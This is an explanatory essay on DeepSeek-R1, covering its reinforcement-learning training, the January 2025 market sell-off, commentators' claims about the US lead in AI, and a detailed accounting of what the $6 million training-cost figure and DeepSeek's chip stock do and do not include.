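# DeepSeek-R1 and the claim that the US lead in AI had vanished

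## DeepSeek-R1 and the argument that the US lead had vanished

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and responds in text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. R1 is a *reasoning model*, meaning that it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1, and let anyone download it. News reports put the cost at about $6 million. On 27 January, the market value of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell by nearly $600 billion, and many commentators concluded that the US had lost its lead in AI.

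The argument that the US lead had vanished combines separate claims about how good R1 was, what it cost, and what American companies had been getting for their money. A person can accept one and reject another.

### How DeepSeek built a reasoning model

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund. DeepSeek took no venture capital and relied on High-Flyer's money, according to Gordon (2025) in the Fortune article *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley’s AI lead*. Liang told Chinese media in 2024 that the difficulty was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, never money. He meant the US *export controls*, which restrict the sale of the best AI chips to China.

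Developers train a model like R1 in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This produces a *base model*, which can continue a passage but hasn't been trained further in conversation or problem-solving. DeepSeek built R1 from the base model of an earlier release, V3, mostly by adding *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones.

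*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's version. The researchers used questions whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics problems with a single correct result or coding tasks with a set of tests. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format, which put the reasoning inside its own pair of tags. The training software then scored each attempt by subtracting the average reward for the 16 attempts and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the model more likely to write text like the four right attempts, without anyone showing it how to reason.

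DeepSeek first trained the base model with this procedure alone, for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its work and tried again more often. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable worked examples, then ran the RL, trained the model on a broader set of samples that included ordinary writing, and finished with a second round of RL.

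R1 is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it. DeepSeek's licence allows commercial use and *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek also published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers.

### From o1 to the sell-off

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that large-scale RL had taught the model to make good use of a *chain of thought*, the written working between question and answer. In November DeepSeek put a preview of its own model on the web, free for up to 50 messages a day. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described its results as comparable to o1-preview's on several mathematics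 and problem-solving tests. DeepSeek was therefore visibly close behind OpenAI two months before the panic over R1.

In late December DeepSeek released V3 and a technical report on it, the source of the famous cost figure. Deirdre Bosa of CNBC reported that, according to DeepSeek, V3 took two months and less than $6 million to build. That sum covered only V3's final training run. Andrej Karpathy, formerly an AI scientist at Tesla, called the sum "a joke of a budget".

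On 15 January DeepSeek (2025) launched a free phone app. R1 followed on 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and within days Trump announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. TechNode (2025) reported that by 27 January the app had passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% that day.

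The $6 million figure had been public for a month by then, so new information about V3's cost did not set off the selling.

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) measured this delay in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, which tracked posts mentioning DeepSeek in six AI communities and eleven academic ones. After 20 January, mentions rose slightly in the groups closest to AI practice, including AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers. They stayed largely flat in other groups until 27 January. In nearly all the groups with enough data to model, activity peaked about a day and a half after the 27th. The spike was the largest for any of five model families between January 2025 and August 2026, and DeepSeek never had a comparable one again. People on Bluesky's topic lists are not a representative sample of the public, and the study cannot separate the effect of the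 app from that of the crash or the press coverage. But it is consistent with the simplest explanation, that specialists noticed the model first and most other people paid attention when it became a news event a week later.

### Why R1 drew the crowd and V3 did not

V3 was already a surprise. Bosa reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of third-party tests. But R1 was the model people talked about, partly because of what they saw on the screen.

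OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users, as Willison (2024) noted on the day of release in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. R1 showed its reasoning, so anyone could type in a puzzle and watch the model try an approach, drop it and start over. Seeing a model's reasoning makes a strong impression, but it is poor evidence that the answers are better. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2025), in *China just redefined the global AI race*, wrote that many researchers already preferred R1 for this openness, but he judged it "not fully adequate" as a replacement for o1.

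The app was also free and carried no advertising, and the reasoning mode was free on DeepSeek's website too. Software developers who paid by volume got R1 for $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), compared with $60 for o1. The day after the release, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the institute Ai2, suggested in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that OpenAI had been able to charge so much partly because o1 was "the only model in town". The most important difference between the two DeepSeek releases is probably that R1 matched a new kind of product, whereas V3 was a cheap entry in a crowded class. R1 also came with a published method, when researchers had previously had little more than company blog posts to go on.

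News coverage soon conflated DeepSeek's releases. A newsletter from Fortune (2025) on 28 January attributed V3's $6 million training cost to R1. The news agency AFP, in Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), wrote that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million "developing its model", but that figure covered one training run, not the whole project. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, described R1 as small enough to run on a laptop. That description fits the small distilled models, but the full R1 is the same size as V3, with more than 600 billion parameters. A reader that week could easily have believed that DeepSeek had released a single model with V3's training cost, R1's scores and the size of the smallest distilled model, which it never did.

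### What people said in January 2025

The most repeated line came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who posted on 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Sputnik, the first satellite in orbit, caused general alarm in the United States when the Soviet Union launched it in 1957. The comparison can be read in two quite different ways. In Fortune, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) said R1 suggested that China had caught up and might be "on the cusp of eclipsing" the United States. Five days after the post, Andreessen's own firm published a different reading, in which the shock was useful and the race was still on. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025) recalled that Sputnik frightened Washington into a crash programme that put Americans on the moon by 1969.

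Trump also took the second line. On 27 January he told House Republicans that DeepSeek's release was "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer 2025), which implies that he thought they could still compete. He added that a faster and cheaper way of making AI could be good for the United States (Nolan 2025).

Others said the lead was gone. Marcus declared the race for AI supremacy "over, at least for now, and the U.S. didn't win", and wrote that Silicon Valley's early advantage in language models had "evaporated". In *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (The Diplomat, 2025), Selina Xu argued that a Chinese model was now as good as the leading American ones and that no laboratory could keep "a real, enduring technological advantage". In a March headline, Fortune described DeepSeek as erasing Silicon Valley's lead.

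These statements were more qualified than they first appear. Marcus immediately added that China had not won or even taken the lead, and predicted a tie. The Spectator then ran the same essay under the title *Has China pulled ahead in the race for AI supremacy?*, although his answer was no. Under the "erased" headline, Gordon wrote that DeepSeek was approaching the cutting edge and warned that its success need not lead to Chinese dominance; the printed magazine titled the article "China launches an AI comeback". Xu made the strongest claim, that China "might be in the lead". These writers all believed that the United States was no longer clearly ahead, which is a strong claim but weaker than some of the headlines.

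A larger group held that the lead was in dispute, or smaller than people had thought. Kathleen Brooks of the trading platform XTB told AFP that China was challenging American dominance, and wondered whether it could win. The columnist Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, wrote that the old assumption of a safe American lead "now looks like hubris". By March the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, believed that the gap had narrowed and that a lead of more than a year or two was no longer realistic, according to Lim (2025) in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) quotes Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, as saying at Davos in the week of R1's release that American companies were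 "probably a year-plus ahead in models", though she cautioned that the outcome was not certain. Her estimate sounds confident and CSIS's was reported as a warning, but the two are compatible.

Some people rejected the news. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla posted on 24 January that DeepSeek was "faking" its low cost as a form of economic warfare. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips and could not admit it. The British defence institute RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* argued that China was unlikely to surpass the United States in the medium term, provided that more computing kept producing better models.

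### The argument in four steps

Xu's essay comes closest to a complete case for the strong conclusion. With the parts that other commentators supplied, it goes like this:

1. R1 is as good as the best American models.
2. DeepSeek made it for about $6 million.
3. So heavy spending on computing buys no lasting advantage.
4. So the American lead in AI is gone.

The first two are claims of fact, but both are less precise than they seem. "The best American models" may mean the best that customers could use in January 2025 or the best that existed. Lambert thought OpenAI was likely ahead with o1's successor, o3, which it had not yet made generally available. The distinction matters for any claim about the *frontier*, the most capable AI models at a given date, because a follower can match the best released models and still trail the unreleased ones. It is also unclear whether the $6 million covers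 the same things as the American sums that people compare it with.

The third step is an inference, and it was persuasive because of what people had believed before. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* recalled that conventional wisdom had credited the United States with a decisive advantage, in part because its companies could afford enormous computing budgets. If a small firm with second-rate chips could catch up, those budgets seemed to have bought very little. But it may be much cheaper to reproduce a result that somebody has already shown to be possible than to reach it first, in which case the follower's spending is a poor measure of what the leader's spending achieved. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued along these lines that DeepSeek could not jump from o1's level to o3's as OpenAI had, because OpenAI had far more chips.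 Marcus, who quoted the remark, thought it gave hardware too much credit and software too little. Xu would presumably answer that going first is worth little if everyone else catches up within months. Most of the serious disagreement about R1 is over this point.

The fourth step also assumes that American companies will stop improving their models, which the commentators mostly left unstated. If American companies keep producing a better model every few months and Chinese companies keep matching it a few months later, no single lead lasts, but the United States stays ahead throughout. Marcus's prediction that new technical leads would last "months or even weeks" is consistent with this.

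Critics of the export controls used the same facts to argue against the policy. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in the Financial Times that by limiting China's access to chips, the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation".

Investors drew a different conclusion, that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's expensive chips if DeepSeek could train models this good on a few thousand weaker ones. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied the same day that cheaper AI would raise total use, and with it the demand for computing. Neither view depends on which country is ahead, since American companies could have kept or lost their lead whether they bought more chips or fewer.

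## What the $6 million training figure counts

The $6 million figure comes from one table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which measures computing in *GPU-hours* (one AI chip in use for one hour). DeepSeek counted 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for *context extension* (extra training that lets a model handle longer texts), and 5,000 for *post-training* (the later stages that turn a base model into a usable assistant). It assumed that a chip rents for $2 an hour, so the total of 2,788,000 GPU-hours came to $5.576 million.

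DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips, so pretraining lasted about 55 days. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back and repeat part of the run, so the training total doesn't include any major restarts.

The number of chip-hours is more certain than the dollar figure, because the $2 hourly rate is an assumed rent and DeepSeek has not published what it paid for its computing. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour to price other Chinese companies' training runs. At those rates, V3's hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

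Directly after the total, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had counted only V3's "official training" and had excluded earlier research and *ablation experiments*, trial runs that each test one design choice. The table also omits the computing used to build an early R1-series model, whose outputs DeepSeek partly relied on to train V3 during post-training.

### The cost of R1 itself

DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025, when it gave one in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The supplement lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, 5,000 for producing the examples used in fine-tuning, and 41,000 for R1. At $2 an hour, the 147,000 GPU-hours come to $294,000.

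| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The R1 entries agree with what DeepSeek wrote about its hardware. It used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero, which is 101,376 GPU-hours, and the same 512 chips for about 80 hours on R1, which is 40,960. (DeepSeek also described the 80 hours as "about 4 days". Four full days would be 96 hours, but the difference is worth only $16,000.)

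The combined total of $5.87 million is slightly too high because it includes $10,000 for V3's own post-training, which R1 did not need. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model. Pretraining makes up more than nine-tenths of the total, and the work specific to R1 about a twentieth. As with V3, the total leaves out preparatory work. DeepSeek first ran experiments on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips.

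Much of the press then treated $294,000 as the cost of the whole model. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* gave it as the cost of training R1. A Reuters report, carried by CTV News, cited it alongside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. The report did not mention V3's cost, although Altman was talking about the kind of training that produces a base model, which the $294,000 excludes.

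Other outlets had the right information but led with the wrong number. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, gave the cost of making R1 as $300,000. Further down, the reporter explained that this came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* gave training costs as $294,000 "all told", then mentioned the $6 million in the next sentence. The smaller number covered only the final stage of training, about a twentieth of the total cost. ITPro still used it to argue against a 2024 projection by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that building a new model could one day cost upwards of $100 billion.

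The September coverage made R1 look 20 times cheaper than it was, which was a worse mistake than the one reporters had made in January. They had attributed V3's cost of $5.6 million to R1, but that figure is close to the combined cost of V3 and R1, so readers got roughly the right idea of what the training runs cost.

### Final-run cost and development cost

The correct total of $5.87 million is only a *final-run cost*, the price of the computing for the training runs that produced the released model. The *development cost* is everything spent to create that model, including experiments, failed runs, staff and a share of the hardware.

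Lambert explained why the two are so far apart in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, written before R1 came out. His team at Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe for its Tülu 3 model, and a table like DeepSeek's would count only one of them under post-training. Laboratories also do many small runs before pretraining to find which ideas are worth trying at full size. Lambert guessed that DeepSeek's pretraining experiments used two to four times as much computing as the run it reported, or $11 million to $22 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. The V3 paper also lists 139 technical authors, whose pay he thought could easily exceed $10 million a year. He thought a year of running DeepSeek, including all its projects, probably cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, though with wide error bars.

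Better evidence on the share of research and development computing spending that goes to final training runs came a year later. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose this spending. Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs behind each company's released models accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. At OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion.

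If DeepSeek's share was in that range, its $5.87 million of final runs would imply between $26 million and $61 million of research computing. This estimate is crude because the shares describe a year's work on all of a company's models, and MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about a single video model, without which it drops to about 12%. A follower like DeepSeek might also need fewer experiments, which would make final runs a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu did not think three companies were enough to settle the question.

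Salaries come on top. When Epoch AI broke down the development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, hardware accounted for 47–67% of it and research staff for 29–49%, with energy making up the small remainder. Applying those proportions to DeepSeek gives a development cost of very roughly $40 million to $120 million. Nobody outside the company knows the real number, and Chinese salaries may well make the staff share smaller. But it is hard to see how the whole project could have cost anything like $6 million. (The chips themselves cost far more: SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, put DeepSeek's investment in them above $500 million, though DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent fund and used them for many projects.)

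A lot of the shock in January 2025 came from comparing DeepSeek's final-run cost with American companies' total spending. Epoch AI, relying on reporting by The Information, put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training models. Dividing $9.7 billion by $5.87 million gives a ratio of more than 1,600, but this compares a company's expenses for a year with the cost of a training run. Anthropic's own models would also look extremely cheap by that comparison. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published nine days after R1, Amodei rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He was defending his own company's position, but the accounting supports him on this point.

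### American training runs on the same basis

Amodei also gave one of the few first-hand figures for an American model, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". He declined to give an exact number, and added that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) collects outside estimates for other models from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These estimates cover the computing cost of training runs, so they are comparable to DeepSeek's figure, but they are uncertain. Altman indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, well above the AI Index's estimate, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*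 (2025).

| Model | Final-run cost | Multiple of V3's cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | 1 | DeepSeek's own count |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "a few $10M's" | 4 to 9, if that means $20–50 million | Amodei |
| GPT-4 | $79 million | 14 | AI Index estimate, in Taboga |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $170 million | 30 | AI Index estimate, in Taboga |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $192 million | 34 | AI Index estimate, in Taboga |

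V3 is still the cheapest by a wide margin, but the other models cost about 4 to 34 times as much, not thousands of times as much. Part of the remaining gap comes from how people priced the computing time. Llama 3.1 405B is the best case for checking this, because Meta published its GPU-hours. As Willison pointed out, Meta used 30,840,000 of them, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, on a similar amount of text. The gap in dollars is larger, at 30 times, because the AI Index estimate works out at about $5.50 per GPU-hour, while DeepSeek assumed $2. At $2 an hour, Llama's training would have cost about $62 million. So a factor of nearly three in the dollar comparison comes from the hourly price, not from how well either company trained its model. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini may contain a similar distortion.

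Most of the elevenfold difference in hours comes from V3 doing less arithmetic per token than Llama 3.1 405B. V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model. In most of its layers, the parameters are split into 256 groups, called experts, and the model uses only eight of them for any given token, plus one more that is always on. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, which is 11 times as many. DeepSeek still ended up with the better model, so its saving over Meta is a real achievement, and it is much easier to believe than a thousandfold saving.

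GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both date from 2023, and training a model of a given quality was getting cheaper every year, so the table cannot show whether V3 beat the existing trend. The table also has no entry for o1, the model R1 is supposed to have matched. OpenAI had given no detailed cost figures for any of its models by the time DeepSeek published R1's, so it is unknown how much cheaper R1 was to train than o1.

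### Whether DeepSeek invented the number

Some people doubted the $6 million figure. On 27 January, Fortune (2025) reported that several experts considered DeepSeek's claims "likely misleading or downright untrue". Whether the claims were misleading and whether they were untrue are questions that need separate answers.

Bank of America's analysts made a milder criticism, calling the $5.58 million figure "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But DeepSeek had stated that omission in the same paragraph as the total, so the criticism is fair to people who repeated the number without the qualification. Stanford HAI also noted that some reports disputed V3's stated cost because it excluded salaries, capital spending and research, which DeepSeek had not claimed to include.

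Wang's claim that DeepSeek had about 50,000 restricted chips concerns what the company owned, so it doesn't contradict the $6 million figure. DeepSeek could have had 50,000 chips and used 2,048 of them, about 4%, to pretrain V3. Amodei granted that DeepSeek might well have had roughly that many chips and still accepted the $6 million figure as stated, although he ran a competitor and argued for tighter export controls in the same essay.

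The accusation that DeepSeek lied about the run itself can be checked with arithmetic, and Epoch AI did so in its newsletter shortly after R1's release. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. In a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count. So V3's pretraining needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

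which Epoch rounded to 3 × 10²⁴. An H800 can perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Running flat out for 55 days, 2,048 of them could do about 1.5 × 10²⁵. V3 therefore needed about 23% of what the chips could theoretically deliver, a share known as *utilisation*.

The 23% figure is plausible, as it falls within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu later assumed for pretraining on this type of chip. Epoch even wondered why the run had cost so much. Its explanation was that the experts sit on different chips, so data has to travel between chips constantly. Epoch roughly estimated that sending every token to its experts over the slower of the cluster's two networks would have taken more than 11 days, and that the other transfers would have taken several times as long. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by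 having the chips calculate while data was in transit and by keeping much of the traffic on the faster network.

An easy mistake in this calculation is to use all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. Someone who did this would find that the run needed about four times the cluster's theoretical maximum compute and conclude that DeepSeek must be lying.

If training V3 had really cost around $50 million, DeepSeek must have either used roughly ten times the reported hours for the same arithmetic or done ten times as much arithmetic. The first would mean its chips ran at about 2% utilisation, which is implausible for a team that had put so much effort into efficiency. The second would require a larger model or more training text. DeepSeek could not have understated the model's size, because anyone can download V3 and count its parameters. The number of training tokens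 is harder to verify, as Amodei pointed out in a footnote, but ten times the reported number would be 148 trillion. That is more than the estimated 130 trillion in all of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers train on.

A smaller lie would be much harder to catch. If DeepSeek had really trained V3 on 20 trillion tokens, pretraining would have cost about $7.2 million instead of $5.3 million, and no outsider could detect the difference from the arithmetic. Nature's peer review does not remove this doubt, because the published GPU-hours are still DeepSeek's own count. ITPro was too quick to say the company "appears vindicated" by the review. Epoch found no evidence of underreporting, which is about as much as an outside check could establish.

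Epoch had more trouble estimating the cost of the RL stage. In January 2025 DeepSeek had not said how many answers R1-Zero produced at each step of training. Epoch therefore used the settings from one of DeepSeek's earlier papers, and took the number of steps and the average length of the answers from the charts. It estimated that everything between V3 and R1 cost about $1 million. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* contains the actual settings.

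| R1-Zero's training | Epoch's assumption, January 2025 | DeepSeek's later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Steps | about 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers in total | about 524 million | about 5.3 million |

Epoch assumed 128 times too many answers per step, a number it had warned was its biggest source of uncertainty, and somewhat too few steps. Together, the two assumptions gave R1-Zero about 100 times too many answers. Yet R1-Zero's real cost of $202,000 was only about a fifth of Epoch's $1 million estimate, so another assumption must have been wrong in the opposite direction.

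Epoch almost certainly overestimated utilisation during RL. It assumed that the chips worked about as efficiently as during pretraining, and judged that a figure below 5% would be unrealistic. But if R1-Zero's answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch also assumed, the disclosed hours imply a utilisation of only about 1%. Longer answers would raise this, though probably not by much. A low figure makes sense because a model writes its answers one token at a time, and the training software has to wait for the slowest answers before it can update the model. In their 2026 calculations, Denain and Wu allowed for RL utilisation as low as 1%.

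None of this changes the total much. Even if R1 had cost the full $1 million that Epoch estimated, the final runs for V3 and R1 together would have cost about $6.6 million.

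## The earlier research, chips and model outputs behind R1

DeepSeek could train V3 and R1 for about $6 million partly because it already had tested methods and a large stock of chips. American AI companies, and later the US government, alleged that it also had the outputs of American models. DeepSeek has described its methods in its papers. Estimates of its chip stock come from outside the company, and it has only partly answered the allegation about outputs.

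### Methods and models from before R1

In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, which contained two of the ideas that later made V3 cheap. One of them, *multi-head latent attention*, saves memory when a model generates text. Each new token depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so the software stores a set of numbers for every earlier token. This *key-value cache* grows with the conversation and takes up chip memory that could otherwise serve other users. DeepSeek's method stores and uses a compressed version of these numbers. SemiAnalysis put the reduction at about 93.3% compared with standard attention, so the same memory can hold roughly 15 times as much conversation. A team spent several months developing the method, and V3's cost table excludes that work.

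The saving carried over to R1. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into writing answers, and R1-Zero wrote millions of them.

V2 also used the mixture-of-experts design. The hard part is spreading the tokens evenly among the experts. If too many go to the same experts, the other chips have to wait for the ones that hold those experts. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, which can make the model slightly worse at predicting text. By V3, DeepSeek could balance the load without relying on the penalty. Amodei singled out DeepSeek's work on the key-value cache and on mixture-of-experts as particularly innovative. He thought V3 was "the real innovation" and R1 much less interesting as engineering.

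R1's training method was also older than R1. DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper, introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which scores each answer against the average of its group. The usual alternative, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second model to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. That model is typically about as large as the first, so it adds a lot of memory and computing. Predicting the reward is also very difficult when answers are long, because a reasoning model may abandon its first approach halfway through. GRPO uses the group's average instead of a second model.

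*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on mathematics problems, using a DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the default value of one setting, but came close after the researchers tuned it. The test is good evidence that GRPO needs less computing power and less tuning, but weak evidence that it produces better models.

DeepSeek used its older models to make R1's training data as well. V2.5 wrote programs that generated test cases for DeepSeek's collection of 7,655 competitive programming problems. V3 rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a readable form, which human annotators then checked, and judged whether some answers matched the reference solutions. The main fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 involved reasoning, and the other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation and partly came from V3's post-training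 data. R1's cost table includes the computing used to produce these examples, but not the cost of building V2.5 or paying the annotators.

The table also omits the trial runs on the 30-billion-parameter model, whose results DeepSeek says gave it the confidence to try the method at full size. DeepSeek did not publish the GPU-hours for these trials, but they probably cost little. Even if they had taken as many hours as R1-Zero itself, they would have added only about $200,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The years of work on V2 and V3 are a much bigger omission.

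Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House science committee in written testimony that V3's final run also drew on hundreds of earlier experiments, which the figure leaves out. (He added that the figure excludes post-training, but V3's table does have an entry for that.)

The American figures for single training runs also omit research. Including it would raise every figure, and the ratio between DeepSeek's and its competitors' might rise or fall.

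Both sides also used research that they didn't pay for. GRPO simplifies an OpenAI method. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict several tokens at once, a technique that *DeepSeek-R1* credits to Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta. SemiAnalysis, in turn, expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent fund, used AI in its trading early on and bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale. After High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek, the two companies kept sharing staff and computing. This history comes from SemiAnalysis, which published its estimate of their chip stock on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek tried out R1's method on A100s that probably came from the 2021 purchase.

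SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek also had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's *Hopper* generation, which includes several different products.

| Chip | Estimated number | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | The generation before Hopper |
| H800 | about 10,000 | The H100's computing power, with slower links between chips |
| H100 | about 10,000 | The full version |
| H20 | about 30,000, by subtraction | Less efficient for training, better for running models |

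The number of H20s is the least certain, because SemiAnalysis gave no separate count and wrote that DeepSeek had many on order. SemiAnalysis put total server spending at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million.

Many people took this to mean 50,000 H100s. Wang had used that number on CNBC, and Amodei repeated it in interviews before correcting himself in a footnote to his essay. He had assumed that "Hopper" meant the H100, the best-known chip of that generation. The difference matters in judging whether the chips were smuggled, because US rules had barred the H100 from China since its release, while the other two Hopper chips had been legal to sell there for at least part of that time.

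Amodei thought the correction did not change the situation much, but it probably means that DeepSeek was further behind in training capacity than he suggested. He guessed that 50,000 Hopper chips put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the major American AI companies, and gave Colossus, the cluster built by Elon Musk's xAI, as an example. If only the 20,000 H100s and H800s count, Colossus was between five and seven and a half times as large, though this overstates the gap because H20s can still do some training.

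The estimate is uncertain. SemiAnalysis presented it as a belief and referred readers to its own model of the chip market for more detail. Amodei warned that the reported total might not be true. Nvidia stated that DeepSeek's advances fully complied with export controls, which is hard to reconcile with 10,000 H100s, though Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so. In its papers, DeepSeek confirms that it used A100s and at least 2,048 H800s but does not mention H100s or H20s in connection with V3 or R1.

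SemiAnalysis also argued that DeepSeek had deliberately left how much computing R1 used out of the January paper, because disclosing it would reveal that the company had more chips than people thought. The figure DeepSeek published in September 2025, 512 chips for less than two weeks, gives no sign of that, but it doesn't show that the estimate of 50,000 chips was wrong.

The $1.6 billion bought equipment that High-Flyer and DeepSeek used for trading, research, training and serving customers, and that they could keep using after R1 came out, so it should not replace the $6 million as the cost of R1. The final runs for V3 and R1 took about 2.9 million GPU-hours. Ten thousand H800s can supply 87.6 million GPU-hours in a year, so the runs used about 3% of the H800s' annual capacity, and less than 1% of that of the whole estimated stock.

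The $6 million figure is compatible with SemiAnalysis's much larger estimate. Suppose that the $1.6 billion and the $944 million pay for the chips over four years. Spread over 50,000 to 60,000 chips running around the clock, that comes to between $1.20 and $1.45 per chip per hour. If the chips are idle a third of the time, it comes to around $2 per hour of use, which is the rental price DeepSeek assumed. The $6 million is therefore roughly the final runs' share of the total that SemiAnalysis estimated.

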